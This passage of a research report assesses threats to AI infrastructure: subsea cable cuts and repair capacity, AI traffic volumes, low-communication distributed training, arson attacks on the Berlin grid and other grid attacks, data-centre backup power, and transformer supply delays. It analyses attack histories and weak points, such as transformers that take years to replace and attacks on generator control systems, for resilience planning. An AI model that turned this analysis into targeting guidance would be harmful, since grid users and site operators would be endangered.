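In October at least four vessels linked to Iran, including three tankers under American sanctions, lingered over cable routes in the Gulf of Oman and at times switched off their tracking systems. Windward, again the source, said the pattern was consistent with either mapping the cables or preparing to damage them. Ynetnews' *Iran-linked ships spotted hovering over subsea internet cables after threats, report says* (2026) relays the Financial Times' account and mentions no cut. It also says Iraq, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar depend entirely on the strait for their international connections, which contradicts Mauldin on the last three.

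### How many cuts were deliberate

According to Steptoe, the International Cable Protection Committee attributes about 1 per cent of the roughly 200 cases of cable damage each year to intent, or about two cases worldwide. That figure can only include cases in which someone established intent, and saboteurs who use an anchor have good reason to make the damage look accidental. If most of the 20-odd breaks in the Baltic and the Arctic since 2024 were deliberate, those two regions alone would account for several a year, and 1 per cent would be much too low.

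Often nobody can tell, at least at first, whether a cable was cut deliberately. In August 2026 two cables off Perth, Australia, broke one after the other while a tanker was moving back and forth over the area in calm weather. Their owner, Subco, said this might be a coincidence and that it wouldn't know the cause until it had inspected the damage. The Maritime Executive's *Suspicious Subsea Cable Breaks Prompt Calls for Investigation in Australia* also quotes a researcher, David Brewster, who thinks Russia or China was fairly obviously behind many of the recent cuts in Europe and around Taiwan.

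Malcolm and Chapsos (2026) interviewed officials and industry representatives over ten months for *The United Kingdom's Subsea Infrastructure*. They found that people who run cables tended to be less suspicious than people who guard them, and that there was some worry that security concerns were crowding out everything else. They think natural hazards and accidents cause most of the damage, but that the risk from Russia in particular is growing.

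Only one of the main incidents, the 2024 Red Sea cuts, clearly involved a weak actor, and the Houthis were shooting at a ship, not at the cables. The suspects in the Baltic and around Taiwan are Russia and China. Syria's operator alleged sabotage, but the allegation doesn't show who was responsible. None of these incidents is a good example of an extremist cell or a lone attacker cutting a subsea cable. That doesn't prove they couldn't, but a group that wanted attention would have easier ways to get it on land.

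### Whether cuts can outrun repairs

Nikolich and Gallo's most important argument is that an adversary can disrupt global communications by damaging cables in several places faster than the repair system can restore them. Rerouting works while one or two cables are out, but each further loss leaves less spare capacity.

Over a long period, the average number of cables out of service equals the number of cuts per year multiplied by the average repair time in years. With 199 faults a year and 32 days for each repair, about 17 of the world's 600 or so cables are out on a typical day, and most users never notice. Doubling the repair time raises this average as much as doubling the number of cuts. Four cuts a year in one sea would leave an average of about a third of a cable out of service if each repair took 32 days, but 1.7 cables if each took five months.

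The Houthis matter more than their one accidental hit suggests, because they can keep repair ships away from broken cables even if they can't cut many themselves. The same is true of Iran. Only one repair vessel was inside the Gulf in March 2026. If two cables had broken there while the Strait of Hormuz was closed, the second would have had to wait until the first was fixed, assuming the ship could work at all.

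IntelliNews' *The Strait of Hormuz is also a digital chokepoint* relays a warning that cables cut in the war could stay cut until it ended, causing an internet blackout across the whole Gulf. Repair delays that long are plausible, but the warning of a Gulf-wide blackout doesn't account for the land links and the cables that reach Saudi Arabia and the Emirates on other coasts. Kuwait or Qatar could still have had a few months of very poor internet service. A user in Ohio, like most people in Europe, would probably have noticed nothing.

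The Red Sea is a harder test because its cables carry most of the traffic between Europe and Asia. In September 2025 it lost four of its roughly 17 cables, and ships repaired almost nothing for months. Connections slowed, but rerouting kept traffic flowing. This is fairly strong evidence that a handful of cuts and a long repair delay are not enough to cause severe disruption. It is weaker evidence about the effects of losing twice as many cables, or of losing the Red Sea and Hormuz together. Madory, quoted by RBC-Ukraine, said that closing both at once would be "a globally disruptive event".

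A threat to cable repair beyond one region would come mainly from great powers. If each repair ties up a ship for three weeks, 22 ships could do about 380 repairs a year, nearly twice as many as are needed now. To overwhelm them, an attacker would have to cut cables in several oceans at once, with enough vessels to continue after navies had started looking for the culprits. Russia might manage that for a while, but the Houthis couldn't.

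Most proposals for wartime repair address that larger threat. Nikolich and Gallo want the United States to designate cables as critical infrastructure and create a federal authority that can decide which cables to repair first. They also want more money for the Cable Security Fleet, a programme that pays private owners to keep cable ships available to the government. The US Navy deactivated its only cable repair ship in 2025. The industry study, as reported by TeleGeography, estimates that maintaining today's level of service worldwide would cost about $3 billion, mostly for 15 replacement ships and five additional ones. That is less than 1 per cent of what American hyperscalers spent on data centres and computing in 2025.

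Faster permits would be cheaper still. Digital Watch's *Accelerating Cable Repairs* summarises a panel that called for a single point of contact in each country, emergency exemptions and permits agreed in advance, and cited Britain, Singapore and Ireland as models. These changes would help even if nobody attacked another cable. CCRC's *The Role of Governments in Subsea Cable Repair* (2026), from an Australian government centre for cable resilience, treats slow repairs in ordinary conditions as a danger in themselves, because an outage can last longer than a country can cope.

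More repair ships and faster permits would have done little to help cable repairs in the Red Sea in 2024, because attackers were firing missiles at passing ships. Iran seems to have noticed how much repairs depend on access. In May 2026, along with the proposed fees, Iranian officials and state-linked media floated a plan to give Iranian companies control over the maintenance and repair of the cables under Hormuz.

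## How much AI work travels through subsea cables

Losing subsea cables could cut distant users off from frontier AI but is very unlikely to stop the models from running. A chatbot's answers contain very little data. Training moves enormous amounts, but mostly inside one campus or over land. The main exception is data centres built to sell computing abroad, which several Gulf states are planning.

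### Answers to users

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words that take up about 5 bytes each. Suppose a million people are receiving answers at once, each at 100 tokens a second, which is much faster than anyone reads. Together they need 4 gigabits a second (Gbit/s). MAREA, a cable across the Atlantic, can carry 200,000 Gbit/s, so the answers would use 0.002 per cent of its capacity.

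That sum leaves out overheads such as addressing and encryption, which add a lot of traffic. Cisco's *AI Impact on Wide Area Networks* (2026) measured real traffic and found that the median AI connection ran at 338 kilobits a second, about 85 times the rate in the sum. Even so, a million such connections would use less than 0.2 per cent of MAREA's capacity.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in 2026 that its models were processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month. If all those tokens travelled as text, they would average about 49 Gbit/s for all of Google's users worldwide. That is a tiny fraction of the more than 6.4 million Gbit/s that international networks were already carrying in 2025, according to SubOptic's *International Bandwidth Demand Surpasses 6.4 Pbps* (2025).

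Images and video use much more data than text. A two-megabyte image holds as much data as 400,000 tokens, and high-definition video needs about 5 megabits per second. Agents fall in between. In a Cisco test, an agent researched a company using 44 web sources and moved 26.8 megabytes, about 70 per cent of it to and from the AI model. Much of an agent's traffic need not cross an ocean if the agent runs in the same data centre as its model.

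| Traffic | Data rate | Share of MAREA's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| A million text streams, without overheads | 4 Gbit/s | 0.002% |
| Every token Google processes, as text | 49 Gbit/s | 0.02% |
| A million AI connections at the measured median | 338 Gbit/s | 0.17% |
| A million agents, each doing the research task every five minutes | 715 Gbit/s | 0.36% |
| A million viewers of AI-generated video | 5,000 Gbit/s | 2.5% |

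These shares will rise. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the number of tokens Google processes for outside developers grew by 40 per cent in three months. If all of Google's token traffic kept growing at that pace, it would fill a cable with MAREA's capacity in about six years. Cisco forecasts that inference will make up a quarter of all network traffic by 2035, but it sells network equipment. TM Forum's *Agentic AI set to transform network design and economics* notes that Cisco extrapolates from a low starting level that it does not specify.

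For now, even a few per cent of a country's cable capacity would be more than enough to carry its AI text after a cut. But the text would share the surviving cables with video and other traffic, so it may slow down unless operators give it priority. The extra delay from a longer route matters less, because Cisco puts typical network delays at 20 to 50 milliseconds, while a model can take several seconds to write an answer. A detour that added 100 milliseconds would hardly bother someone chatting with a model, but an agent that consulted its model a hundred times in a row would lose ten seconds.

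When a country loses every link, its users lose the chatbot completely, however little data its answers contain, unless there is a copy of the model on their side of the break. Copying a model is technically easy. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which can be sent in 160 seconds at 100 Gbit/s. But running the copy requires a suitable data centre nearby, and *Connecting the AI Revolution* (Mauldin, 2026) reports that the big cloud companies have concentrated theirs in the United States, Europe and Asia. A user in Kenya is therefore less likely than one in Germany to have a data centre nearby that can run the model.

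Satellites could carry some of the load. Steptoe argues that they can't replace cables because a single fibre pair in the 2Africa cable is designed to carry as much as a million satellite connections, and for a whole economy that seems right. The comparison implies about 21 megabits a second for each satellite connection, enough for about 60 AI conversations at once at the median rate Cisco measured. A ministry or a hospital could probably keep using a foreign chatbot by satellite while most of the country was offline.

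### Why ordinary training stays on land

Training transfers the same amount of data, 2 terabytes, repeatedly. The usual way to divide training between sites is data parallelism, in which each site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of data. Each site then calculates a gradient, which has one number for every parameter showing how to adjust it to improve the model. A gradient is therefore about as large as the model. The sites exchange and combine their gradients, then make the same adjustment to every copy before starting the next batch.

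The Chinese model DeepSeek V3 took about 235,000 of these steps, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). If a trillion-parameter model needed as many steps and each exchange took 160 seconds, the exchanges alone would take 435 days. To cut each exchange to a quarter of a second, a single training run would need 64,000 Gbit/s, about a third of MAREA's capacity.

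Companies can get that kind of capacity on land. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a hypothetical 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and each batch takes about five seconds to process. The links would carry 6 million Gbit/s, thirty times as much as MAREA, and each exchange would take around 220 milliseconds. Light covers the distance in 24 milliseconds. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

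Doing this across an ocean would be much harder. Each link in the design needs about 120 pairs of fibres. A cable on land can hold up to 144, Steptoe says, but today's subsea cables typically have 16 to 24.

Companies have started to split training across data centres. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring data-centre buildings, Nvidia has tested training between two data centres 1,000 km apart, and Microsoft plans a network for training across several regions. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power, partly because each extra link adds a point of failure. But these links run through places such as Illinois and Georgia, where Iran and the Houthis cannot blockade them.

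Karam's claim that training moves massive datasets across continents is true of some projects, but that doesn't make them depend on cables day to day. Meta trained one of its largest models, Llama 4 Behemoth, on more than 30 trillion tokens. That is about 150 terabytes of text, which would take a little over three hours to send at 100 Gbit/s. Video collections are far bigger, but a developer needs to move them only once and can do so before training starts.

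### Training with rare exchanges

Some newer training methods need far less communication between sites, which could in principle allow training across subsea cables. Most are based on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes how each site independently trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps. The system then calculates how each copy has changed since the last shared version, averages the changes and uses the average to update the shared model. Each site resumes training from the updated model.

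The original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. At that interval, training a trillion-parameter model with five-second steps would require sending 2 terabytes every 42 minutes, an average of 6.4 Gbit/s, which almost any international cable could carry.

However, the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and quality falls as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. A company that has spent billions of dollars on chips will be reluctant to accept that loss.

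Later versions have reduced the communication further. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) exchanges only part of the model at a time, continues training while the data travels, and compresses each number to four bits. It reached about the same quality as ordinary training with 400 times less bandwidth. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues at Google, also lets sites train without waiting for each other. A central program combines updates from whichever sites have sent them, and a site that drops out can rejoin later.

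In a simulation of constant hardware failures among 1.2 million chips, 88 per cent of the computing time went to useful work when the chips were split into eight groups, compared with 58 per cent for conventional training that could also continue without its failed parts. The simulation covered chip failures rather than cable cuts, but a site losing its connection should affect the rest of the system in much the same way.

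*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google has also used the method over real distances, training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions connected by links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that volunteers trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections, and that it performed competitively with some older models trained in data centres.

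None of these is a frontier model. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet used about a thousandth of the training compute of frontier models. It doubts that frontier companies will train over the internet, since they can afford better-connected data centres. They may well use the same techniques to train across their own campuses. If some of those campuses were overseas, training would depend on subsea cables more than it does now, but a cut would temporarily remove one site's contribution without stopping the run.

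### Gulf campuses that sell computing abroad

Steptoe calls the Gulf's ability to export computing reliably "completely dependent" on the region's subsea cables. Those cables probably have enough capacity. Ten million simultaneous AI connections at Cisco's median rate would fill about a sixth of one fibre pair on the 2Africa cable, which has 16 pairs. But a Gulf campus also needs its cable route to stay open, and its foreign customers need to believe that it will.

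By Steptoe's own account, "completely" is too strong for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which have the biggest plans and can use routes that avoid the Strait of Hormuz. The customer's location matters too. An Emirati campus can reach customers in India without using Hormuz or the Red Sea, but its most direct cables to Europe go through the Red Sea, where cable cuts in September 2025 slowed Microsoft's cloud.

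Governments and telecoms companies are therefore looking for ways to reach Europe by land. The Saudi operator stc is spending $800 million on SilkLink, which would revive a route through Jordan and Syria to Turkey that the Syrian civil war severed. WorldLink, a $700 million project by Iraqi and Emirati companies, would run from the UAE to Iraq and on to Turkey. It avoids the Red Sea, but its first stretch is a subsea cable through the Gulf, so it would not end the UAE's dependence on Hormuz. Steptoe treats WorldLink as going ahead, but *Rewiring the Internet* (Öztürk, 2026) said in June that it appeared unviable because of the war.

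A third route, under the Caspian Sea between Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan, was due to open in the third quarter of 2026. It bypasses both the Middle East and Russia, which helps traffic between Europe and Asia but does little for a data centre in Abu Dhabi. Land cables can carry plenty of data, but each one crosses several countries, any of which can delay it or become unsafe. This is a particular risk in Syria and Iraq.

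New subsea cables would help more, but several have stalled. When Meta suspended the Gulf section of 2Africa in March, much of the cable was already on the seabed but not yet connected. Öztürk reports that the contractor, Alcatel Submarine Networks, told clients it could no longer work safely in the Gulf, and that its cable-laying ship was stranded off Saudi Arabia. SEA-ME-WE 6, another cable meant to link Asia and Europe, faced indefinite postponement. Work may not resume quickly even after the fighting ends. The German Marshall Fund expects mines and unexploded debris to make laying and repairing cables difficult.

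The halt does not reduce existing traffic, but new campuses may open before the backup routes meant to make them reliable, at a time when investors are having doubts. Capacity's *Iran-US war puts subsea cable network on a knife-edge* (2026) reported in the first week of March that several large data-centre projects in the UAE were under review, although damage to data centres could explain the reviews equally well. Meta is also planning Project Waterworth, a 50,000 km cable from the United States to India via Brazil and South Africa that avoids the Middle East. If other companies choose similar routes, the Gulf could get fewer new connections than it expected, even in peacetime.

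A campus that loses its foreign customers could still use its chips to serve local users or train models. Training within one campus needs almost no outside connection, and the finished model fits on a portable hard drive. So the leverage that Iran or the Houthis might get from Gulf cables is mainly over the sale of inference abroad, which is a small part of the business for the world's AI companies but the purpose of the investment for Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

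### The missing traffic data

Nobody outside the large companies knows how much AI traffic crosses borders. Mauldin says it can't be separated from other international demand. Content and cloud companies accounted for 75 per cent of the international bandwidth in use in 2025, but that includes video, social media and ordinary cloud services. Brian Washburn of the research firm Omdia explains in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Hyperscalers Dominance of Subsea Cable Capacity to Increase in the AI Era* that much of this traffic runs over private fibre that outsiders can't monitor. MTN Consulting's *Petabits per Rack* finds no comprehensive public study of AI traffic and describes the telecoms industry as "flying partially blind".

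Two trends could make cables more important than the estimates here suggest. Google already moves computing jobs between data centres around the world to find spare power and chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic are building private networks to connect their own sites. Telecoms operators said in May 2025 that AI had barely affected their traffic except on links between data centres (Attwood 2025, *Outside of data-centre interconnect, AI has had a limited impact*). There is no public figure for how many of those links cross an ocean.

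The most useful figures would be the share of each country's AI requests that overseas data centres answer, and how many of those requests closer data centres could handle. Operators could also publish how much training data and how many model updates they send between continents, and how many AI requests failed or slowed down during the Red Sea cuts. The total volume of text matters much less, because Google's tokens would fit into 2.5 per cent of one cable's capacity even if the estimate for them were a hundred times too low.

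## What attacks on power grids show about AI sites

Small groups have successfully attacked infrastructure on land, but not at sea. Arsonists blacked out parts of Berlin twice in four months, and the group that claimed the second attack, in January 2026, cited AI's energy demand as one of its reasons. Both times, the grid operator restored power to everyone within five days. To gain leverage over frontier AI, a group would probably have to keep a large AI site without power for weeks, and such a site has stronger grid connections and far more backup power than a Berlin suburb.

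### What the attacks did

| Attack | Who lost power | Time to restore | Reported cost | Culprits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, California, April 2013 | No major outage | 27 days to repair the substation | About $15 million | Unknown |
| Moore County, North Carolina, December 2022 | About 45,000 customers | Four days | Unclear | Unknown |
| Tesla's factory near Berlin, March 2024 | The factory and some nearby homes | About six days for the factory | Almost $1 billion | Volcano Group claimed it |
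| Berlin, September 2025 | About 50,000 households and businesses | About 60 hours | Up to €70 million | Four far-left suspects |
| Berlin, January 2026 | About 45,400 households and 2,200 businesses | Four and a half days | Millions of euros | Volcano Group claimed it |
| Berlin, October 2026 | 19 businesses | 106 minutes | Not yet known | Unknown; a new group claimed it |

The attackers at Metcalf damaged 17 transformers, but the utility avoided a blackout by sending power around the substation and asking other plants to generate more. Moore County had fewer ways to replace the lost power. Nobody has established who carried out either attack or why, and the police had made no arrests for the Moore County attack by March 2026.

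The Tesla case is the closest parallel to an attack on an AI campus, because the attackers singled out one large industrial customer. BISI's *Environmental Activism or Terrorism?* reports that environmental campaigners were already fighting the factory's expansion, and puts the loss at almost $1 billion. Most of that must be lost production, since the damaged power equipment was worth a tiny fraction of it. The factory reopened, and two months later the local council approved a version of the expansion.

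*Consequences of the Berlin blackout*, published by the Warsaw research institute OSW, describes the Volcano Group (Vulkangruppe) as a loose set of independent far-left cells active in and around Berlin since 2011. German security services think it unlikely that a foreign state was behind the group's attacks. If they are right, the group is a weak actor with no navy, territory or state sponsor.

OSW also attributes the September 2025 attack to the group. The Munich Eye's *Berlin Power Outage Suspects Challenge Seizure of Mobile Devices* reports that whoever claimed the attack online described it as a strike against the Adlershof technology park, whose tenants work in fields including computing, robotics and defence. Mandurino's *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (2026) gives a damage estimate of up to €70 million. Most of the people who lost power had nothing to do with the park.

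The October 2026 attackers hit a business park and came much closer to their intended target. In Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Linksextremistischer Brandanschlag auf die Stromversorgung in der Nacht zum 5. Oktober 2026* (2026), a written exchange between members of the city's parliament and its government, the members quote a claim by a group called Children of Wrath, which wanted to punish three technology companies for making products with military uses. The grid operator brought in a mobile generator, and the businesses had power again in under two hours.

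### How Berlin got its power back

The January outage began before half past six on a Saturday morning. According to the official timeline in the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Krisenmanagement des Senats bei Stromausfall II* (2026), the grid operator had reconnected about 10,000 households after 30 hours and another 5,000 by Sunday evening. About 20,000 households waited until the fifth day. A separate answer from the Abgeordnetenhaus puts full restoration at 20:30 on 7 January, 110 hours after the power failed.

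The crews had not repaired all the damage by then. Stromnetz Berlin's *Electricity is now restored for everyone* (2026), a notice from the grid operator, explains that customers had been relying on temporary connections and that work on a second temporary line was still under way. An outage can therefore be much shorter than the repair, as it was at Metcalf. DW's *German prosecutors open terror probe into Berlin blackout* (2026) reported on 6 January that the operator was aiming to restore power on Thursday afternoon, so power came back a day earlier than planned.

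Customers with their own backup power fared much better that week than those without. Hospitals in the area treated their inpatients throughout, using emergency generators and later a replacement supply, according to the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin. DW's *Power outage costs Berlin economy millions of euros* (2026) describes an industrial complex where most of the 150 companies had to stop work, although one design firm kept going on electricity from a car. A large data centre is much more like the hospitals than like these companies, because it has its own backup power.

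### Whether a group could keep a site dark

If each attack caused an outage as long as Berlin's, keeping one site without power for a month would take six or seven successful attacks in a row. After the first, the attackers would return to a place full of police and repair crews. There is no public sign that anyone in the six cases above tried to attack the same connection again before the power came back.

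The closest case to a sustained campaign came in September 2026, when someone attacked or tried to attack the German grid at several places within about a week. *Utilities call for tighter grid security after fresh attacks* (Wehrmann, 2026) reports that the first two incidents temporarily took 4.2 GW of coal power offline in western Germany and shut down one generating unit in the east. The western loss alone was nearly twice the planned capacity of Microsoft's Wisconsin campus, but Wehrmann mentions no blackout. A large grid can usually replace lost generation from elsewhere, while a district that loses its local cables may have no other way to get power.

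The campaign was short. German police found and disabled 12 more devices after a tip from a member of the public, according to The Straits Times' *Explosives found at two more electricity substations in Germany* (2026). On 8 September they arrested a 48-year-old man who the interior minister believed was acting alone (Associated Press, in ABC News' *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search*, 2026).

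People who attacked once and then stopped have done better at avoiding the police. Ford and Burke (2026), in *Germany news*, reported that the authorities offered €1 million for information about the January blackout. News that federal police had identified suspects did not come until July. *Anschlag auf Strom in Adlershof* (2026) reported that investigators were still working on the case against their four suspects a year after the September 2025 attack. One quick arrest is weak evidence for a general rule, but the pattern is plausible because each further attack leaves more evidence and puts more people on the lookout.

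The American record partly contradicts this. Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cites a review of fifty years of infrastructure terrorism, which found that people with very different ideologies had turned to sabotage. American extremists carried out or planned 194 attacks on infrastructure and related businesses between 1970 and mid-2025, or three to four a year. The count includes plots that police stopped. Environmental and animal-rights extremists were responsible for 142 of the attacks and plots, and the far right and anti-government groups for the other 52.

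Members of two environmental and animal-rights movements, the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front, carried out 239 arsons and bombings between 1995 and 2010. Many of these are not included in the count of 194. Small cells can evidently sustain a campaign for years if they keep choosing new targets. Such a campaign could raise security and insurance costs for a whole industry, but that is different from keeping one heavily guarded campus out of action.

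The two main American traditions also have different aims. The environmentalists mostly attacked businesses they objected to, and usually tried to avoid hurting anyone. Far-right plotters have more often targeted the grid itself, hoping a blackout would help bring down society. Someone who wants a particular data centre closed has more in common with the environmentalists, but a far-right attack on the grid could cut off a data centre's power by accident.

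Lists of blackouts also leave out attacks that fail to cut power. In February 2026 a 23-year-old man from New York attacked a substation in Nevada and died there, apparently by suicide. WaterISAC's *Incident Report* (2026), from a security network for American water utilities, says he did no significant damage and nobody lost power. Police found books from several extremist movements with opposing views in his hotel room, and he had told relatives that he wanted to get on the news. The report mentions no grievance about AI.

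### How an AI campus differs from a city district

A large AI campus usually takes its power directly from the high-voltage transmission grid, often over more than one line. Losing one line doesn't necessarily cut it off, although a second line helps only if the two don't fail together. If the grid supply fails, batteries take over almost instantly and carry the load for a few minutes while diesel generators start. Data centres commonly keep enough diesel for a day or two.

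That would have covered all of the October 2026 outage in Berlin and perhaps the first two days of the one in January. After that, the site would need fuel deliveries. A generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre of diesel per kilowatt-hour, so a campus drawing 1,000 MW would need about 6 million litres a day, or around 200 tanker lorries. An operator could make the fuel last twice as long by pausing enough training to halve the power draw, while still answering users.

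Borrowed generators might restore power to a suburb, but they could not supply the campus. German utilities want a reserve of mobile generators that could restore supply within 24 hours of an attack, according to Clean Energy Wire. At a typical 3,000 kilowatt-hours a year each, the 45,400 households in the January blackout draw about 16 MW on average. The computing hardware at Colossus 2 has about 80 times as much power, so a site of that size depends on the backup power its owner has already installed.

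Owners may not install enough backup power to run everything. Backup for a gigawatt is expensive, and a training run regularly saves its progress and can resume from the last saved copy. Owners may reasonably choose to protect inference fully and accept an occasional interruption to training. A data centre described as having backup might therefore be able to keep a chatbot running during a power cut but not continue training the next model.

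Campuses that burn gas on site can run through a grid blackout. But turbines break down and need maintenance, and a site without a grid connection can fall back only on its own spare units. The safest arrangement is a grid connection plus enough generation on site, but developers who turned to gas because they couldn't get a connection don't yet have that option.

If a campus lost all its backup power and stood idle for 110 hours, as long as the last households in Berlin waited for power, it would lose about 1.3 per cent of its computing for the year. For half a million chips at the rental price of an H100, a little over $15,000 a year, that is about $95 million in lost rent. This is roughly the scale of the damage in Berlin in September 2025 and far below the estimate for Tesla. A company might lose more if the outage delayed an important model or drove customers away, but it could absorb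 a single outage of that length. The loss would be much larger if an attack destroyed a large power transformer, which can take years to replace.

### The Virginia load loss

On 10 July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, caused a series of brief voltage dips. The cause was an equipment failure rather than an attack. Within a minute and a half, about 60 data centres switched to backup power to protect their equipment, removing about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid. That is more electricity than any single AI site operating in late 2026 uses for computing.

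The backup had worked for the data centres, but it made the grid operators' job harder, because supply and demand have to match from second to second. When so much demand disappears, voltage and frequency rise and power plants have to cut their output quickly. Operators kept the system stable, but staff then had to reconnect the data centres by hand, which took hours. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, noted in its review that planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a big power plant but much less for the sudden loss of big customers.

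A larger drop could in principle make power plants disconnect too, and the blackout would mainly affect homes and businesses without generators. Data centres can therefore make electricity less reliable for their neighbours while remaining fairly safe themselves. This may matter more for public opinion about AI than for AI's supply of computing. The incident is weak evidence about sabotage, since it doesn't show that a small group could cause a similar one on purpose.

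### Who wants to attack AI

The Volcano Group's statement in January 2026 is the clearest link so far between opposition to AI and a large blackout. Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* reports that the group named the fossil fuel economy and "energy-guzzling" technologies such as AI as its targets. AI was one of many grievances, and the group's call for sabotage covered air travel, arms factories, yachts and golf courses as well as data centres and the chip industry.

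The attack cut off about twenty homes for every business. The group apologised to poorer residents, and within days it said that it would have chosen a warmer time of year had it known the consequences. People claiming to be the founders of the original Volcano Group then published a statement rejecting attacks on basic services, though nobody can verify who wrote it. Even so, the reaction suggests that anyone who attacks AI through the public grid faces a practical problem, because most of the harm falls on people they don't want to hurt.

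Two attacks in the United States in April 2026 were more directly connected with AI. Someone fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and investigators reportedly found a note reading "No Data Centers". Days later, someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Federal prosecutors charged a Texas man, alleging in the indictment that he was carrying a document that advocated violence against AI executives and investors. The courts had not settled the allegations in either case when the Counter Extremism Project described them.

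The Counter Extremism Project says that two incidents do not establish a unified movement. It also cites the Soufan Center, another security research group, which found hundreds of threatening posts about AI but judged them a small fraction of the whole discussion. Most opponents of AI act within the law. They come from across the political spectrum and worry about jobs, electricity prices, water and surveillance. This breadth could produce more attackers, but it also makes it harder for them to organise around a common demand.

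The other grid attacks of 2026 add little evidence of an anti-AI movement. The letters that German police found in September were about fossil fuels, the October group objected to military technology, and the man in Nevada had no clear ideology. The two attacks most clearly motivated by opposition to AI hit people's homes and interrupted no computing. So far, the Volcano Group is the only real example of attackers who both have a specific quarrel with AI and are able to black out a district.

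This could change quickly. Many more data centres are under construction, and the Counter Extremism Project points out that a data centre gives opponents of AI something nearby to be angry at. It also expects tighter security at the main sites to push attackers towards less protected people and places. That would seriously endanger local officials and company staff, even if it never gave anyone control over the supply of compute.

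### Cyberattacks on the grid

Hackers have caused blackouts too, though much shorter ones. In December 2015 an attack on Ukrainian electricity companies cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. A year later another cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. Western governments blame Russian military intelligence for both. Poland blamed Russia for attacks in December 2025 on Polish wind and solar sites and a heat and power plant, but these caused no outage.

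Berlin's arsonists left people without power for far longer than some of the world's most capable state hackers did in Ukraine. Ukrainian crews could restore power by operating equipment by hand, because the hackers had switched it off without destroying much. Attacks on a grid's control systems are also hard to prepare, because the systems vary between companies and require specialist knowledge.

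AI is making the knowledge needed to attack a power grid easier to get. Models can already find software flaws and carry out long technical tasks that used to need a skilled team, so a small group may soon be able to attempt intrusions that once required a state. The same tools help grid companies find their own flaws, but a company may take months to fix equipment that it can't easily switch off. More groups will probably be able to cause outages of a few hours, but a data centre with working generators can keep running through these. An intrusion into the data centre's own power or cooling controls would be more dangerous, because generators don't help if the system that manages them has failed.

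## Why a lost transformer is slow to replace

Berlin's grid operator restored power within days because crews can run temporary lines around a burnt cable, but they can't improvise a large power transformer. American buyers waited about two and a half years for one in 2025, and recent estimates for the largest units are two to four years. An AI company that lost one could probably shorten the wait somewhat, but even two months of idle chips would cost it far more than a spare transformer.

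### What the machine does and how manufacturers build it

A transformer has two coils of wire around a steel core. Alternating current in one coil creates a changing magnetic field in the core, which produces a voltage in the other coil. The ratio of the voltages matches the ratio of the turns, so a transformer with coils of 1,000 and 100 turns reduces 345,000 volts to 34,500.

Grids use high voltages to lose less energy as heat. At ten times the voltage, a line needs a tenth of the current to carry the same power. The heat lost in the wire is proportional to the square of the current, so it falls to a hundredth. The largest transformers are about the size of a two-storey house and weigh up to 400 tons, according to Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026).

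Manufacturers design each transformer for the site where it will be installed, based on the voltages on both sides, the power it has to carry, the surge it must survive when something fails nearby, and the space available. A spare from another substation may therefore not be suitable.

A transformer's core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, whose aligned crystals let it magnetise easily and waste little energy as heat. Only one mill in the United States makes it. Alimento (2026), in *America Makes The Wrong Steel For Its Transformer Supply Chain*, calls this steel one of the main bottlenecks. Copper may be another. Yao and Dvorkin (2026), in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, calculate that ordinary transformers with a total capacity of one gigavolt-ampere (GVA), roughly what a 1,000 MW campus needs, contain about 1,030 tons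 of steel and 66 tons of copper. The smaller transformers inside data centres need over four times as much copper for the same capacity.

Workers wind and insulate the coils largely by hand, dry out the insulation and fill the tank with oil. They then test the transformer at well above its normal voltage, and if it fails, they may have to take it apart. Crews usually drain the oil before shipping and load the transformer onto a special railcar or a trailer with many axles. The route must have bridges that can bear the weight.

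### How long buyers wait

The most widely quoted waiting times come from Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy. Its survey for the second quarter of 2025 found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power plants to the grid, according to Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. *24+ Month Lead Times* (Fayyaz, 2026) reports that large units typically took seven to 14 months before the pandemic.

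Estimates from 2026 of the wait for a new transformer vary, partly because some give a typical wait and others the worst case. Ben Boucher, a Wood Mackenzie analyst, told Channel Dive that large units take up to three years. PwC analysts said up to four, according to pv magazine (2026). Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives lower figures of over 12 months for most power transformers and over 24 for the largest. Rystad also thinks the worst of the shortage may be over for some products and regions, as buyers turn to suppliers in Turkey, China, South Korea and India, according to Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*.

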